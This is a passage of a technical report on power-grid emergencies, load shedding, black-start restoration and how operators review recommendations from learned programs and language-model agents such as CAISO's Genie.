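The operator on duty may also have little practice at manual load shedding. Cassiadoro and colleagues note that some high-impact tasks are so rare that an employee may never perform them in a career, yet must remain competent at them. They suggest simulators that adapt to the learner, since existing ones tend to follow a fixed script.

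### Iberia, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, automatic load-shedding schemes in Spain and Portugal worked as designed, but the grid still collapsed. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls it the first blackout in Europe to begin with excessively high voltage.

The grid had oscillated twice in the half-hour before. Operators damped the oscillations by connecting more lines and reducing exports to France and Portugal, which left the lines more lightly loaded and so pushed voltage up. Spain's wind and solar plants did little to hold it down, since most absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. Several conventional power stations that were supposed to regulate voltage also absorbed less reactive power than the rules required.

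At 12:32:57 a transformer in Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, followed by 928 MW across five provinces within the next two seconds. Including smaller units, Spain had lost about 2,500 MW by 12:33:18, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and tripped more plants.

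Only then did the frequency fall far enough to start the shedding. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) gives the steps:

| Frequency | What happened |
|---|---|
| 49.5 Hz | Relays disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps at hydroelectric stations; a gas plant in the east also tripped |
| 49.3 Hz | Relays disconnected another 588 MW of pumps |
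| 49.0 Hz | Relays began to cut off industrial and ordinary customers, including 1,402 MW connected directly to the transmission grid |
| 48.46 Hz | The alternating-current lines to France tripped |
| 47.79 Hz | A nuclear unit tripped, and three more nuclear units and two gas plants followed within about a second |

The scheme disconnects pumps first because they only move water uphill for later use, so no household loses power. It shed nearly 4,000 MW of pumps and large customers, as well as ordinary customers, but generators kept disconnecting. The Spanish system collapsed at 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the Granada trip and about five seconds after shedding began. The trade publication Digital Substation puts the total loss at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal.

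Shedding made the voltage problem worse. Disconnecting customers reduces the flow on the lines, which raises the voltage, and high voltage was tripping the generators. Red Eléctrica says the shedding extended the problem into the northern half of the country. EPRI, discussing load-shedding schemes in general, likewise finds that on grids with weak voltage control they tend to worsen overvoltage and can speed up a collapse. EPRI worked for Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations in Spain, while Red Eléctrica blames generators for much of the event. The two sides have opposite interests in the dispute over causes, so their agreement makes this point somewhat more credible. ENTSO-E's panel, led by experts from grid operators the blackout did not affect, concluded that the high voltage prevented shedding from stopping the collapse.

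Shedding load was not necessarily a mistake. Thousands of megawatts of generation had been lost, and the frequency would have fallen faster if the relays had not acted. By that stage, there would have been a blackout either way. Red Eléctrica argues that more inertia would not have prevented it either, since it would only have slowed the fall in frequency while generators continued to trip.

Another preset instruction made the shortage worse. Operators had earlier set the direct-current link to France to export a constant 1,000 MW to damp the oscillations. That setting had been reasonable half an hour before, but the link kept exporting the same amount while relays were cutting off Spanish customers, and it stopped only as the system collapsed.

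Acting on voltage before the first trip could have helped more. Operators had disconnected shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down. When the voltage rose again, they had to reconnect the reactors by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in service, and operators had no time to connect the rest. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning.

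Local controllers can switch such equipment automatically, and France does this for about half of its own. According to EPRI, 35 devices switched automatically during a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022 and helped prevent a collapse. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a reposted section of the panel's final report, records that the voltage in Spain was above 110% of nominal for only 16 seconds. Europe's incident scale counts a voltage violation only after more than 30 seconds. Sixteen seconds was also too short for a control room to switch reactors one by one, so human control of the reactors was a weakness here. The panel recommended that defence plans, the sets of automatic emergency measures that include load shedding, also deal with fast changes in voltage.

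### Learned emergency shedding

Fixed relays shed the same blocks of load whatever has gone wrong, so researchers have tried to train programs that choose how much to cut and where. The best-known project is HADREC, at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), with funding from the US government's energy research agency, ARPA-E. HADREC stands for high-performance adaptive deep-reinforcement-learning-based real-time emergency control.

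Much of its published work concerns the low voltage that stalled air conditioners can cause after a fault. Disconnecting some of the load lets the voltage recover. In *Accelerated Derivative-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Grid Emergency Voltage Control*, Renke Huang and colleagues at PNNL trained a program to do this on two standard simulated grids with 39 and 300 buses, or connection points. They compared it with model predictive control (the method RTE uses for congestion) and proximal policy optimisation (a common reinforcement-learning algorithm). They reported that their method was more computationally efficient than both, learned more reliably and worked well on faults outside its training set.

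A 300-bus grid is small beside a national one, and the faults came from a simulator the researchers had set up. There appears to be no public record of HADREC or any other learned shedding program disconnecting real customers. In 2021, while the project was under way, Cassiadoro and colleagues listed it among possible virtual assistants for preventive control and mitigation plans, a more modest role than its name suggests. They also recommended a study of human factors before any such tool is used in a control room.

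Shadow mode does little to help move a load-shedding program out of simulation, because real emergencies are rare and no one could tell from the log whether the grid would have survived with the program's cuts.

A harder problem is that a program trained on low-voltage emergencies learns that shedding load helps by raising the voltage. In Iberia on 28 April, the same effect was harmful. A learned controller could in principle recognise the difference, because it can measure voltage and frequency together. But it would need training on this kind of cascade, and none had occurred on a European grid before 2025.

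### Approving the rule instead of the act

Defenders of automatic shedding argue that people cannot approve a disconnection that must happen within two seconds, but they can approve the rule that triggers it. They can debate the thresholds, test the relays and decide which customers to protect without time pressure. In some respects this is better than approval during a crisis, when an operator would have to choose between neighbourhoods in seconds and could not consult anyone. The British relays in 2019 are good evidence for this argument.

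The argument depends on the action helping when the trigger fires. Low frequency usually means that demand exceeds supply, so cutting demand is usually right. In Iberia, demand did exceed supply, but cutting it still failed because the rule did not account for voltage. The generators' overvoltage protection also followed preset rules, and ENTSO-E's panel found that many of the settings did not comply with the requirements or did not suit the system's needs. Although each owner had approved its own settings, nobody had approved how they would work together.

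The effect of a relay rule can also change even if the rule doesn't. Suppose engineers assign a relay to a feeder with 10 MW of demand, and residents later install solar panels that produce 7 MW at noon. Opening the feeder at noon would then relieve the grid of only 3 MW. If the panels produced 12 MW, opening the feeder would remove a net 2 MW of supply and deepen the shortage. EPRI reports that in the last five years, schemes around the world have increasingly shed less load than expected in major events, and gives local generation as one explanation.

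Shedding too much load is also a danger. After a blackout in the Dominican Republic on 11 November 2025, IEUASD, a university institute there, tentatively suggested that plants may have tripped on low voltage before the shedding began, or that the shedding may have been too large for the remaining plants to stabilise the frequency. In the second case, a rule that people had approved in advance would have helped cause the blackout.

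Advance approval therefore has to be renewed. EPRI says that many operators used to check the load available for shedding once a year or less, and mainly for times of peak demand. Some now check more often, and a few display the expected amount live in the control room. Others are redesigning their schemes so that they adapt to conditions.

A learned program is harder to approve in this way than a table of thresholds, because its tests lack the emergencies that matter most. A hard cap on how much load the program may cut would limit the damage from a bad choice, but would not ensure that it cuts enough.

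Learned software could be useful before the emergency, when there is more time to decide. PNNL has developed a tool called TRAST that adapts the settings of remedial action schemes, which are preset automatic responses to particular grid problems. A similar program for load shedding might propose an hourly list of feeders for the relays to be ready to open, leaving out those exporting solar power. Simple relays would still disconnect the feeders. An operator would have minutes to review the list and could keep the previous one if something looked wrong, such as a gas-processing plant on a feeder marked for shedding.

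## Restarting a grid after a blackout

If load shedding fails and a grid collapses, operators have to restore it piece by piece. This takes hours, so people have time to approve most steps. But one mistake can black out everything restored so far, sometimes within seconds. A black start is a restart without supply from a neighbouring grid.

### From one generator to a connected grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and control systems have to run first. A black start therefore begins at a station with its own small source, such as a diesel generator. If this first station trips later, the operators may lose everything connected to it and have to begin again. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) allowed for this when it studied restarting the grid from small local generators. Its *Final Findings and Proposals for Electricity System Restoration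 from DERs* (2023) requires the first generator to be able to start at least three times in succession.

The operators then energise a line to carry power to customers and other stations. An unloaded line produces reactive power, which raises the voltage. If the line produces more than the generator can absorb, overvoltage protection may trip the generator. Switching on a transformer can also draw a surge of current that causes overvoltages for several seconds. Faults are harder to detect at this stage because a lone generator typically supplies about a tenth of the usual fault current, so relays on their normal settings may not react.

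Next, the operators connect customers in blocks. Some demand helps the generator run steadily, but connecting too large a block lowers the frequency and can trip the generator.

Power from the first station lets others start. A wind farm that joined at full output could push the frequency too high, so under NESO's procedure the local company closes the breaker for each new generator only after that generator has been told to produce nothing.

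By this stage the grid may be split into several islands, separate areas that each run at their own frequency, as the two halves of Europe did in 2021. Before joining two islands, operators have to match their frequencies and voltages and wait until their voltage waves line up. If the frequencies differ by 0.1 hertz (Hz), the waves drift in and out of step once every ten seconds. A breaker that must close within 10 degrees of alignment then has a window of 0.56 seconds, so a relay normally checks the alignment before the breaker can close. Closing at the worst moment puts twice the normal voltage across the breaker, and the resulting surge can damage generators and trip both islands.

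### How large a block can an island accept?

Suppose an island has one 20-megawatt (MW) generator. Its rotor stores 80 megajoules (MJ) of energy at 50 Hz, and its output can rise by 1 MW per second. When operators connect a block of demand of P MW, the generator takes P seconds to catch up. The rotor supplies the shortfall during that time, a total of P²/2 MJ.

British rules for this kind of step allow the frequency to fall to 47.5 Hz, or 95% of normal. Stored energy varies with the square of the frequency, so the rotor can release 80 × (1 − 0.95²), or 7.8 MJ. Setting P²/2 equal to 7.8 gives a maximum block of about 3.9 MW.

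That is about 20% of the generator's rating. NESO gives a range of roughly 10% to 50% for conventional generators, with hydro probably at the low end, and up to 100% for a fast battery.

The operators also have to allow for higher demand than usual, because heaters and refrigerators all start together after an outage. Demand can be twice the normal forecast, although the excess fades within about 30 minutes. A feeder that normally takes 2.5 MW might therefore take 5 MW, which in this example would pull the frequency down to 45.9 Hz if the generator did not trip first. A battery that supplied 2 MW within 0.2 seconds would keep the frequency above 48.4 Hz, but no operator could start it that quickly by hand.

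### Britain's restoration-zone controller

Britain's established plan is to restart the grid using large power stations and cables to other countries. Distributed ReStart, a project that ran from January 2019 to October 2023, tested whether generators on local networks could also restart it. National Grid ESO (now NESO) worked on the project with the network company SP Energy Networks and the consultancy TNEI. NESO's *Distributed ReStart* page lists a budget of £11.7 million.

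In the project's design, one "anchor" generator starts an island on the local network, and other generators and batteries help it grow. A restoration-zone controller balances the island and works with the software the local distribution company already uses to operate switches. The table shows how NESO divided the work in 2021.

| Task | What the software does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
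| Choose where to start | Reports which generators are available | The national operator declares a black start and tells the local company which zone to start |
| Prepare the network | Checks that measured voltages are zero, changes relay settings and carries out planned switching | An engineer starts the sequence and confirms the result |
| Energise lines | Carries out a planned sequence, trying twice before it stops for help | An engineer triggers each sequence |
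| Reconnect customers | Connects blocks that the island can accept | An engineer starts the process, can abort it, and must approve any block that might be too large |
| Balance the island | Adjusts generators and batteries continuously, and sheds load as a last resort | An engineer switches balancing on and can stop it |
| Join the wider grid | Matches frequency and voltage, after which a relay closes the breaker | An engineer requests the connection |

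The controller can act on its own within set limits during each phase, but needs approval to move to the next. In Scotland, the transmission company can choose which zones to start, so that more zones can run at once.

The national operator also gives up some control. Once it tells the local company to begin, the company can keep expanding the island within the planned zone without further permission. Earlier drafts required more calls between control rooms, but exercises with operators showed that some were unnecessary. The national operator must still approve energising the transmission network, because that affects other restoration plans.

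### What the live trials showed

At Galloway in south-west Scotland, a small hydro generator energised 60 km of high-voltage line, several large transformers and the cables of two wind farms. Turbines at both wind farms then joined the island. At Chapelcross, also in southern Scotland, a biomass plant energised the transmission network up to 400 kilovolts. According to NESO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, engineers at Chapelcross used the generators' existing controls and switched the network by hand, while the prototype of the new controller ran only against a simulation.

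The controller was tested live at Redhouse, using a battery as the anchor. National Grid ESO's *The critical role of innovation in delivering a net zero* dates the trial to June 2023 and calls it a world first. The prototype controller balanced the island, managed the battery's charge and reconnected the island to the main grid. This is good evidence that these functions work on real equipment, but it comes from one site. NESO's list of results from the three trials covers lines, transformers, wind turbines and a solar farm, but doesn't include reconnecting homes or businesses.

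The trials also showed how easily an island can collapse. Overvoltages kept tripping an anchor generator until engineers connected a temporary bank of resistors to damp them. A relay that times the closing of the breaker also helped, cutting the surge into a transformer to about 10% of the worst case.

Automation may save less time than these results suggest. NESO estimated that restoring the Chapelcross zone and connecting it to the transmission network could take up to 14 hours, including up to eight before anything was live. People would spend those eight hours finding out what was available, agreeing a plan and preparing the generator. Reconnecting ten blocks of customers would take about 100 minutes, much of it spent waiting for the extra demand to fade.

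In 2022, NESO launched restoration tenders for south-east England and the north that included local generators, with services due to begin in 2025. The 2023 report describes these as plans and records no controller in permanent service. A new British restoration standard, planned to take effect around December 2026, requires the industry to be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all of it within five days.

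### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

After the Iberian blackout, operators had two national grids to restart. Spain had help from France and Morocco. According to ENTSO-E's 2025 account, the first line from France was back in service at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, and the link with Morocco at 13:04. Meanwhile, hydro stations inside Spain began their own black starts. The trade publication Power Peak Digest reports that eight islands were operating by 15:30.

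Portugal was slower to start. According to ENTSO-E, its two black-start plants failed at first and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26. The first line from Spain came back at 18:36 and sped up the restoration. Operators finished restoring Portugal's transmission grid at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00. Restoring power to customers took longer. According to *Análisis de las circunstancias que concurrieron en el cero eléctrico*, by the Spanish government's committee of inquiry (Comité 28 A), 99.95% of demand was back at 07:00, about eighteen and a half hours after the blackout.

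Some lines also tripped repeatedly during the restoration. heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, a press report on the expert panel's findings, confirms that some black-start units failed but still lists the restoration among the things that went well. Both judgements are reasonable, because a restoration plan has to allow for failures. If eight plants each had a 90% chance of starting, and their faults were unrelated, there would be a 57% chance that at least one failed, so a plan that needed all eight would probably fail, whether people or software carried it out.

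More frequent tests could reduce failures. Digital Substation's summary of the panel's final report describes mandatory black-start tests every three years, or after significant changes to a plant's voltage regulator or protection. A change to either could make an earlier successful test irrelevant.

### Chile, February 2025

Chile's blackout of 25 February 2025 began with an attempt to restore a communications channel. A double-circuit line was carrying about 1,800 MW towards the centre and south of the country, and a communications fault had left one of its protection functions inactive. At 15:15:41, as the channel was recovering, the protection opened the line although there was no fault on it. The grid split in two, according to the official fault study by Chile's grid coordinator, *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025).

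The southern island had too little generation and collapsed in about five seconds, despite automatic load shedding. The northern island had too much generation. Automatic schemes disconnected some generators and the island settled for a while, but high voltage then tripped more equipment, and it collapsed about four minutes after the split. The country lost all 11,066 MW of demand. If the northern island had survived, operators could have used it to restart the rest of the grid.

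The coordinator said it had restored 90% of household consumption by midnight, in a statement carried by La Página, a Salvadoran news site. That was less than nine hours after the collapse. The figure reached 94% by morning, according to the Argentine newspaper Hoy Día. The government had imposed an overnight curfew across most of the country.

Operators followed a national recovery plan and separate schemes for individual areas and zones, according to *Comunicaciones durante el evento ocurrido en el SEN* (2025), a reply to the coordinator's inquiry about communications during the blackout. The number of companies involved helps explain the inquiry, since the fault study lists well over a hundred that had to report on the event. The Chilean journalist Karen Peña reported that the electricity regulator later brought charges against the coordinator's governing board and eight companies.

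### Plans and drills

A restoration plan lets people settle some of these coordination questions beforehand. NERC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* (EOP-005-3), a North American standard, requires each transmission operator to have a plan approved by its reliability coordinator. The plan covers the period until operators can choose which customers to reconnect next without putting frequency or voltage first. TOP-001, the standard that lets operators shed load, also gives them the authority to issue orders during that period.

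NERC's *Reliability Standard EOP-006-3* requires the reliability coordinator to train its operators in restoration every year, including how to coordinate other companies and reconnect separate areas. The coordinator must also hold two drills, exercises or simulations each year with transmission operators and generating companies.

An operator also needs evidence that the plan would work. The previous version of the restoration standard, NERC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* (2015), required operators to check their plans at least every five years, using real events, simulations or tests. They had to show, among other things, that the black-start units could energise the route to the next power station and supply the first customers. Simulation is the easiest method but may miss problems. NESO found that engineers often lack data on equipment, especially transformers, and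 that simulated results may then differ from live tests.

### Automation or telephone calls

The same lack of data makes restoration hard to automate, and as with emergency load shedding, real cases are too rare to provide enough. A program also needs current information about the grid, but a blackout can disable the sensors and communications that supply it. NESO's controller checks that the zone is dead before starting, but a failed voltage sensor may read zero even when the zone is live. Staff may have to visit substations to find damaged equipment or operate switches that no longer respond to remote commands.

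One company's software can't make every decision either, because the generator's owner knows how much fuel it has, the local company knows its feeders, and the national operator has to choose which areas to connect first. In NESO's exercises, participants worried that engineers under pressure could leave the same call with different understandings of what they had agreed. To prevent this, the person receiving an instruction usually repeats it back, which takes time.

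The opposing argument is that there are too many small generators to coordinate this way. Simon Harrison, a member of the project's independent advisory panel, told Utility Week that "you could easily overwhelm distribution control room staff" with the number of assets and the amount of information. Delay can also make restarting harder, because substation batteries run down and, after about eight hours without power, the oil in a wind turbine's gearbox may be too cold for the turbine to restart.

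Harrison's argument is convincing for balancing an island, which takes many small adjustments and sometimes a response within a fraction of a second. It applies less to choosing where to begin, which takes fewer decisions and depends on information that people may have to gather by telephone. NESO expects one engineer to supervise a zone for much of the process, but more than one while customers are being reconnected, because someone has to forecast their demand.

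The manual fallback is the weakest part of the design. If the controller fails, engineers at the local company have to control the island's frequency by hand, which they never do in normal operation. NESO concluded that even frequent, high-quality training would not remove the risk of an engineer doing this for the first time in a real emergency. In its 2021 exercises, which involved more than 120 people, NESO assumed that the automation worked and left out frequency control. It recommended that future training cover controller failures, and that local companies always give priority to zones where the controller is working.

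## How well operators check machine recommendations

In a white paper on artificial intelligence, NERC describes an operator who at first examines each recommendation and later approves them by habit. A person still approves every action, but this makes a system safer only if that person rejects some of the wrong recommendations. FLISR's manual mode, RTE's proposed assistant and Britain's restoration-zone controller all depend on operators doing so.

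*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approving each decision turns into "rubber-stamping" when too many requests arrive. Operators can also make the opposite mistake of refusing good advice, which was the more common of the two in a small experiment at PNNL, the US government laboratory behind HADREC.

### One operator in a replica control room

Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested an assistant called ACAT with a single participant. ACAT used a neural network to recommend actions that would keep a grid within its limits if a line or transformer failed. The participant worked in a replica control room on a simulated 118-bus grid. After a training session, he tackled each of seven problems both with and without ACAT, and he was free to ignore its advice.

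The researchers recorded how long he took, how much equipment he changed and how far the grid remained outside its limits. A sensor harness measured the variation between his heartbeats, which tends to fall as mental effort rises. He also rated his workload and his trust in ACAT after each trial.

In five of the seven problems, the participant trusted ACAT less than the written operating procedures on every aspect of trust in the questionnaire. His average ratings there ranged from 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5 for ACAT, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the procedures. He trusted it less because it identified substations by number, although operators know them by name, and because it recommended load shedding too often. He solved every problem without shedding load. He said that interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem without it, and in several problems he didn't use it. The heartbeat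 data suggested more mental effort with ACAT in three of the six problems analysed, although his workload ratings barely differed.

His scepticism did not always help him. In one problem, he took about twice as long with ACAT and still trusted it less than the procedures, but the penalty score for his equipment changes fell by half. He had already solved that problem without ACAT, so practice may explain part of the improvement. In another, he tested a solution that cleared every violation, but skipped one step, switching a reactor, when he carried it out. He was confident he didn't need it, and the simulated grid ended up outside its limits.

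The study did not measure how often operators catch errors, and one person's results could not show this for operators in general. ACAT was also an early prototype, no real customers were at risk, and three part-day sessions are too short for a habit to form. The experiment does show that an operator may reject advice because it is hard to read, whether or not it is correct. A utility that counts refusals as evidence of careful checking could therefore be mistaken.

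### What PNNL's 85% measures

Operators could check more selectively if they knew which recommendations were likely to be wrong. Fallon, Yin and Anderson (2022), in *Method for Generating Expert Derived Confidence Scores*, tried to give operators this information for a program that sorted frequency disturbances on the eastern US grid into generator trips and other events. The paper describes the program as 85% reliable, meaning that it classified about 85% of events correctly. PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) incorrectly calls this average over many decisions a "confidence score", which describes a single decision.

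That average is a poor guide to how far to trust a particular alert. Only 42 of the 207 events were generator trips, so a program that always answered "other event" would have been right 80% of the time. PNNL's program missed eight trips and reported 62, of which 28 (45%) had not happened. These counts give 83% correct, slightly below the published figure.

An expert who had trained transmission operators tried to learn the program's weaknesses. He first studied 62 events with the program's mistakes labelled. He then spent three hours on 62 more, estimating how likely the program was to classify each one correctly and giving a reason for each estimate. His estimates did not significantly predict the program's errors (p = 0.29, so chance could easily explain the weak relationship). The program's own confidence score did predict them (p = 0.002), and averaging that score with his estimates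 worked slightly better.

PNNL's press release *Want Better AI?* (2023) calls the human contribution "a marked improvement" and says the confidence score's accuracy doubled in some analyses, but doesn't give the figures. The 2022 results support only the narrower claim that an expert's estimate may add something to the program's own score.

The expert may still have been good at classifying the events himself, which is a different task from predicting when a program will fail. An operator approving a recommendation can look at the frequency trace and decide what happened, but only if the screen shows the trace as well as the program's answer.

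### Bias, awareness and skill

Automation bias is the tendency to adopt a machine's recommendation in place of one's own judgement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites 1999 aviation research by Skitka and colleagues, in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. The operator in the FLISR simulator study who followed a plan for the wrong outage made a similar error. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that the bias can persist even when a person keeps formal authority over the decision.

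Situational awareness means knowing what state the grid is in and where it is heading. Operators build it partly by working through problems, so a program that solves those problems for them may leave them less aware. CIGRÉ, an international association of power-system engineers, warns that reducing human oversight can weaken people's understanding of what an AI system's outputs mean for operations. Wickens and colleagues measured a related effect in 2015 in a simulation of an industrial process. According to Fallon and colleagues, automation bias made participants worse at diagnosing faults in the automation and increased their workload.

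Takeover skill is the ability to do the job when the program stops. Wenskovitch and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that automation errors had the most severe consequences at the highest levels of automation. Either loss of skill or loss of awareness would produce this pattern, and an operator may suffer from both in an emergency. NESO's exercises could not separate the two either, because they left out manual frequency control.

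Experiments from other professions are only a partial guide to how grid operators check machine recommendations. A test of habitual approval has to measure the effect of advice that people see many times, and *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers how to do this. The studies it reviews include work on radiology, mammography and teams of drones, and a control-room experiment by Abbas and colleagues. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in transmission grid control rooms as "still in its infancy", so few transmission operators can have used such tools long enough to become complacent.

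### Ten errors in a thousand recommendations

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 recommendations and 1% of them are wrong. These figures are illustrative.

| Share of errors that operators catch | Errors stopped | Errors carried out |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 1 |
| 60% | 6 | 4 |
| 30% | 3 | 7 |
| 0% | 0 | 10 |

Suppose 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If habit lowers the share of errors operators catch from 60% to 30%, they let through seven errors instead of four. The log would barely change, with three more approvals and three fewer refusals. Operators who refuse more often can also block good actions. If they catch six errors but refuse 5% of the 990 correct recommendations, they block about 50 good actions.

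The average also doesn't show when the errors happen. Emergencies are rare in training data, so a learned system is more likely to be wrong in them. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 recommendations come during emergencies and include six of the ten errors. Operators catch three of the four routine errors but, with less time to check, only three of the six in emergencies. The overall catch rate is still 60%, but three of the four missed errors occur in emergencies.

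Three of those four now occur in emergencies, when a mistake is likely to do the most harm. Operators accept a wrong recommendation in 15% of emergency cases, compared with 0.1% of routine ones. Because they see only one error in every 245 routine recommendations, they have little reason to suspect that nearly one in three will be wrong in an emergency.

### Designing the approval step

An approval step should fit the way operators already test an action. Anderson, Kincic and colleagues explain in *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (2024) that an experienced operator typically recognises a familiar pattern, thinks of one remedy and imagines the result, considering another only if the first seems inadequate. Operators usually know which way an action will push the grid. They know, for example, that connecting a capacitor will raise the local voltage. They find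 it much harder to estimate the size of the effect when the grid is in an unusual state, so they also run computer simulations.

The approval screen could show such a simulation, but it also needs independent raw measurements, which are a better test because the simulation and the program may share the same faulty map of the grid. An operator can compare the power flowing into a busbar with the power flowing out, or notice current on a line that the map shows as disconnected. An operator who doubts the sensors may have to phone a crew.

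GridOptions, the Dutch planning tool, offers several plans, so an operator has to choose one instead of clicking "accept". This could make operators less likely to approve plans out of habit, unless they get used to taking the one at the top of the list. Offering several plans suits next-day planning better than emergencies, when, according to Anderson and colleagues, operators tend to consider one remedy at a time.

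Another remedy is to require a reason for each approval. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* discusses "cognitive forcing functions", design features that prompt people to think before they rely on a recommendation. But PNNL's expert wrote a reason for each of his estimates, often with counts of similar cases, and the estimates still failed to predict the program's errors, so a written reason is weak evidence of a good check. Asking operators for their own diagnosis before they see the recommendation may work better, because they cannot simply justify the program's answer.

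Writing reasons also takes time. The expert spent about three minutes on each event, and at that pace 1,000 recommendations would take 48 hours. A utility could require written reasons only for high-consequence actions and let the program make routine changes within an operating envelope. With fewer requests to review, operators should also be less likely to rubber-stamp them.

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is for trainers to plant recommendations they know are wrong and count how many of them the operators refuse. This takes many test cases, because an operator who catches six out of ten could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. Catching 60 out of 100 narrows the range to about 50% to 70%. In a live control room, the software would have to block any planted command the operator accepted. A simulator avoids the risk of a planted command reaching real equipment,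 but operators who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual.

Seeing many planted errors might also lead operators to distrust a program that is usually right. PNNL's expert, for example, based his initial view of the program's reliability on the share of mistakes in the examples he studied. Trainers can reduce this problem by telling operators the real error rate and explaining each test afterwards. Fallon and colleagues planned something similar for their next study, in which people would predict the program's decisions, receive feedback and repeat the test until they reached a minimum standard.

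An approval request also needs a deadline, and the program should never treat silence as consent. Anderson and colleagues report that operators must clear violations of the most critical grid limits within 15 minutes. In the ACAT experiment, the slowest solution without the assistant took about ten minutes (605 seconds, assuming the published times are in seconds). If a real operator needed that long, the request would have to expire after about five minutes to leave time for a manual solution. The slowest solution with ACAT took 918 seconds, which would have missed the 15-minute limit.

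The safe default when the request expires depends on the action. For planned switching, it is usually to do nothing. An overloaded line may trip if nobody acts, so the default there might be a small curtailment that people have approved in advance and an alarm to a second operator.

None of these measures preserves operators' ability to take over, which requires practice without the program. A control room could schedule regular shifts without it, much as the Trane cooling trials alternated between controllers. These shifts would maintain routine skills, but operators need a simulator to practise for emergencies. Every few months, the utility could time them on comparable simulated faults with and without the program. If they began to take longer without it than the real grid allows, manual operation would no longer be a usable fallback.

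## Language-model agents in grid operations

A language-model agent is a program that works towards a goal in repeated steps. It reads information, decides what to do next, calls other software to do it, and uses the result to choose the next step. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that errors can accumulate as the steps repeat. An operator who approves an agent's proposal may also have more to check than a single recommendation, because the agent may have chosen which data to read, which tools to run and how to state the problem.

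*Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, introduced eGridGPT, a language-model system for control rooms, and called for rigorous testing and human oversight. Agents of this kind now help review maintenance requests at a grid operator in California. The few prototypes that act on a grid still do so in simulators, according to *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for governing such agents.

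### Genie at the California grid operator

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of the state's high-voltage grid and oversees reliability across much of the western United States. Companies send it a request when they want to take a line or power station out of service. The industry calls this an outage, although customers usually keep their supply. Staff check that each request is complete and study how the outage would affect the grid and the electricity market.

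*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026), an article about a conference panel by an executive at Open Access Technology International (OATI), reports that CAISO's western centre receives more than 500 new requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment each day. Reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time. OATI built a set of agents called Genie to help with this work.

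One Genie agent reviews the next day's outages each night and flags anomalies. A second answers questions about operating procedures and past outages, with citations. A third monitors critical outages and alerts staff to new problems. Khuhro also mentions "autonomous agents" that events can trigger, but describes their work as analysis, monitoring and advice.

None of the public accounts describes Genie opening a switch or changing a power station's output. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO's own description of the prototype, says that its suggestions will remain advisory and that operators will keep the final decision. The evidence that Genie has moved beyond a trial comes from OATI. CAISO's *2025 Year in Review* still called the project a pilot, but Khuhro reports that it is now live in production. He also describes a live display of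 spare generating capacity. CAISO's May slides, *RC West Summer 2026 Readiness Meeting* (2026), mention an unnamed AI tool for monitoring next-day capacity that was still being tested.

Genie can affect the grid without controlling equipment because CAISO uses the requests in its market and reliability studies. Suppose two requests would take both lines into a town out of service on the same afternoon. If Genie doesn't flag the conflict and the reviewer relies on it, the town could lose power. Khuhro says the panel discussed how to test for missed events and recommended comparing AI results with those of established methods and keeping people involved. He does not report how many problems Genie misses.

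He reports that Genie analyses more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, or about one a second. Forty hours for 700 requests is about three and a half minutes each, but the two times are not comparable because staff still have to review Genie's work. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that the first measure of success was whether Genie reduced review time. Review time would also fall if staff checked less carefully, so CAISO would need to track missed problems as well. During the pilot, staff tested each agent separately, which makes it easier to find the source of an error.

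### One agent cycle in a simulator

Konjicija and Peleš (2026), in *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning*, describe a research agent called AgentiGrid. A user types a goal in plain language, and the program then repeats this cycle:

1. It gives the language model the goal, a description of the grid, a table of earlier attempts and a summary of the latest simulation.
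2. The model proposes a command in a fixed format, such as a new output for a power station.
3. Ordinary code checks the command against the grid data. If the command is invalid, the code rejects it and returns an error message.
4. The code applies valid commands to a copy of the grid file.
5. A power-flow solver calculates the resulting voltages and flows.
6. The code checks these results for limit violations, records the attempt and sends a summary back to the model.

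The cycle ends when the model marks the task complete, a critical error occurs, or the program reaches its maximum number of attempts. A user can pause the cycle or add instructions while it runs.

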